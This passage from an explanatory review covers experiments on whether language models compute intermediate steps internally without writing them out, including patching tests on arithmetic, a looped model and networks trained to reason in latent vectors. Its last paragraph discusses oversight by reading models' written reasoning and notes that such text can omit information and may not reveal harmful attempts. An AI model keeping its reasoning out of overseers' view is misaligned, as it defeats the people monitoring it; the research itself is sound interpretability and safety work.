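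The model therefore doesn't seem to compute b and then pass it on through those tokens. The digits in the question continued to affect the answer up to about layer 23 of 28, so the calculation apparently happens late, close to the answer. Shalev Merin notes that the model could also have memorized the answers for combinations of three small digits. When the paired problems had different answers, the same replacement produced the other problem's answer in about 8 percent of cases, so the model may carry some information weakly before it answers. An ordinary probe would have suggested that it carries much more, because the probe identified b at the last token of the prompt up to 58 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for always guessing the most common value. However, the model didn't use the state at that token to produce its answer.

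By contrast, the small network that Lin and colleagues trained on ordered sums used the result of each premise at the end of that premise. It had trained on hundreds of thousands of problems of exactly that form, each with several steps, and couldn't memorize them all. A large model may not need to use b as an intermediate step to answer two-step sums of single digits.

Looped models can reuse the same layers, which might help them compute intermediate results. Shalev Merin tested one, Ouro-1.4B, on word problems whose answer is a + b - c or a - b - c. Just before the last digit of the answer, the model's state varied with the operation in the problem. The intermediate value accounted for less than 1 percent of the remaining variation, and the test can't distinguish that value from the final answer with c added back. Replacing it changed the answer in about 4 percent of pairs, compared with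 0.3 percent for a random replacement, so it is unclear whether the model uses the value.

There is also little sign that each loop adds a step of reasoning. When Ouro-1.4B had to answer GSM8K problems directly, its accuracy was 6.5 percent after one loop, 20 percent after two and 23 percent after four. Most of the improvement came from the second loop, which also helps on tests without arithmetic.

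### Internal vectors in place of written steps

A model that produces internal vectors before it answers could in principle do more serial computation than a single forward pass allows. In February 2026, Liang and Pan examined a three-layer network that produces six such vectors. They trained it with CODI, a method that teaches one network both to write out its steps and to produce vectors instead. When the network produces vectors, it learns to match the internal state it has just before the answer when it writes out the steps.

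In a two-step problem, the network receives three numbers. If they are 3, 4 and 2, the intermediate result is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 and the answer is 13 × 2 + 1 = 27. The intermediate result showed up in all six vectors when read with the logit lens.

To find out where the network used the intermediate result, Liang and Pan changed the second number and then restored internal states from the original problem. Restoring the state at the marker before the vectors brought back the right answer every time. Restoring the first vector worked in about 80 percent of cases, and restoring the second in the lower layers worked in about 70 percent. Restoring any of the later vectors had no effect, although the intermediate result was readable there too. The network copied the third number straight to the answer position and combined it there with the intermediate result.

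So the network went step by step on these short chains. On longer ones, up to 31 steps, it usually kept only the last one or two intermediate results. Varying the number of vectors from 1 to 20 or the number of layers from two to seven didn't make the network go through more of the chain.

Liang and Pan checked whether lost information explains this, rather than something peculiar to modular arithmetic, by designing a task in which each step looks up the next state in a table. When some tables sent several states to the same result, the network again kept only the last intermediate result on long chains. When every table sent each state to a different result, even the last intermediate result was no longer readable. The network evidently exploited lost information when it could, but the extra vectors weren't enough to make it follow a long chain when no information was lost.

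These networks have only a few layers and were trained on a single task, so large models with internal vectors may behave differently. But the experiments show that a network given room for intermediate steps won't necessarily use it to carry them out.

### What the training data leaves unknown

Researchers know exactly which problems a network has seen in the small experiments, but only the developers know this for large commercial models. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o and Claude may have trained on artificial sums much like theirs, which would make the models look better than they are. Greenblatt suspects that most of the competition problems appear somewhere in the models' training text, though probably without the answers next to them.

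The same uncertainty affects any explanation of the progress since 2024. In small networks, the ability to chain facts depends on the number of layers, the ratio of combined to single facts and whether each fact has appeared in second position. Outsiders know none of this for GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro, so they can't tell whether the newer models have more depth, more practice on similar problems or a better method. They also can't inspect these models' internal states. The experiments on the unnamed country and the unwritten sum used a model with 7 billion weights.

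How much a model can work out without writing down steps also matters to people who oversee AI systems by reading their written reasoning. Balesni and colleagues point out that such oversight is reliable only if models need to write their reasoning down. Anthropic expects that if Claude Mythos Preview doesn't discuss a topic in its reasoning text, any step-by-step thinking about it must fit into a single forward pass. Anthropic also warns that the text can omit important information and that reading it does not reliably reveal whether a model is attempting something harmful.
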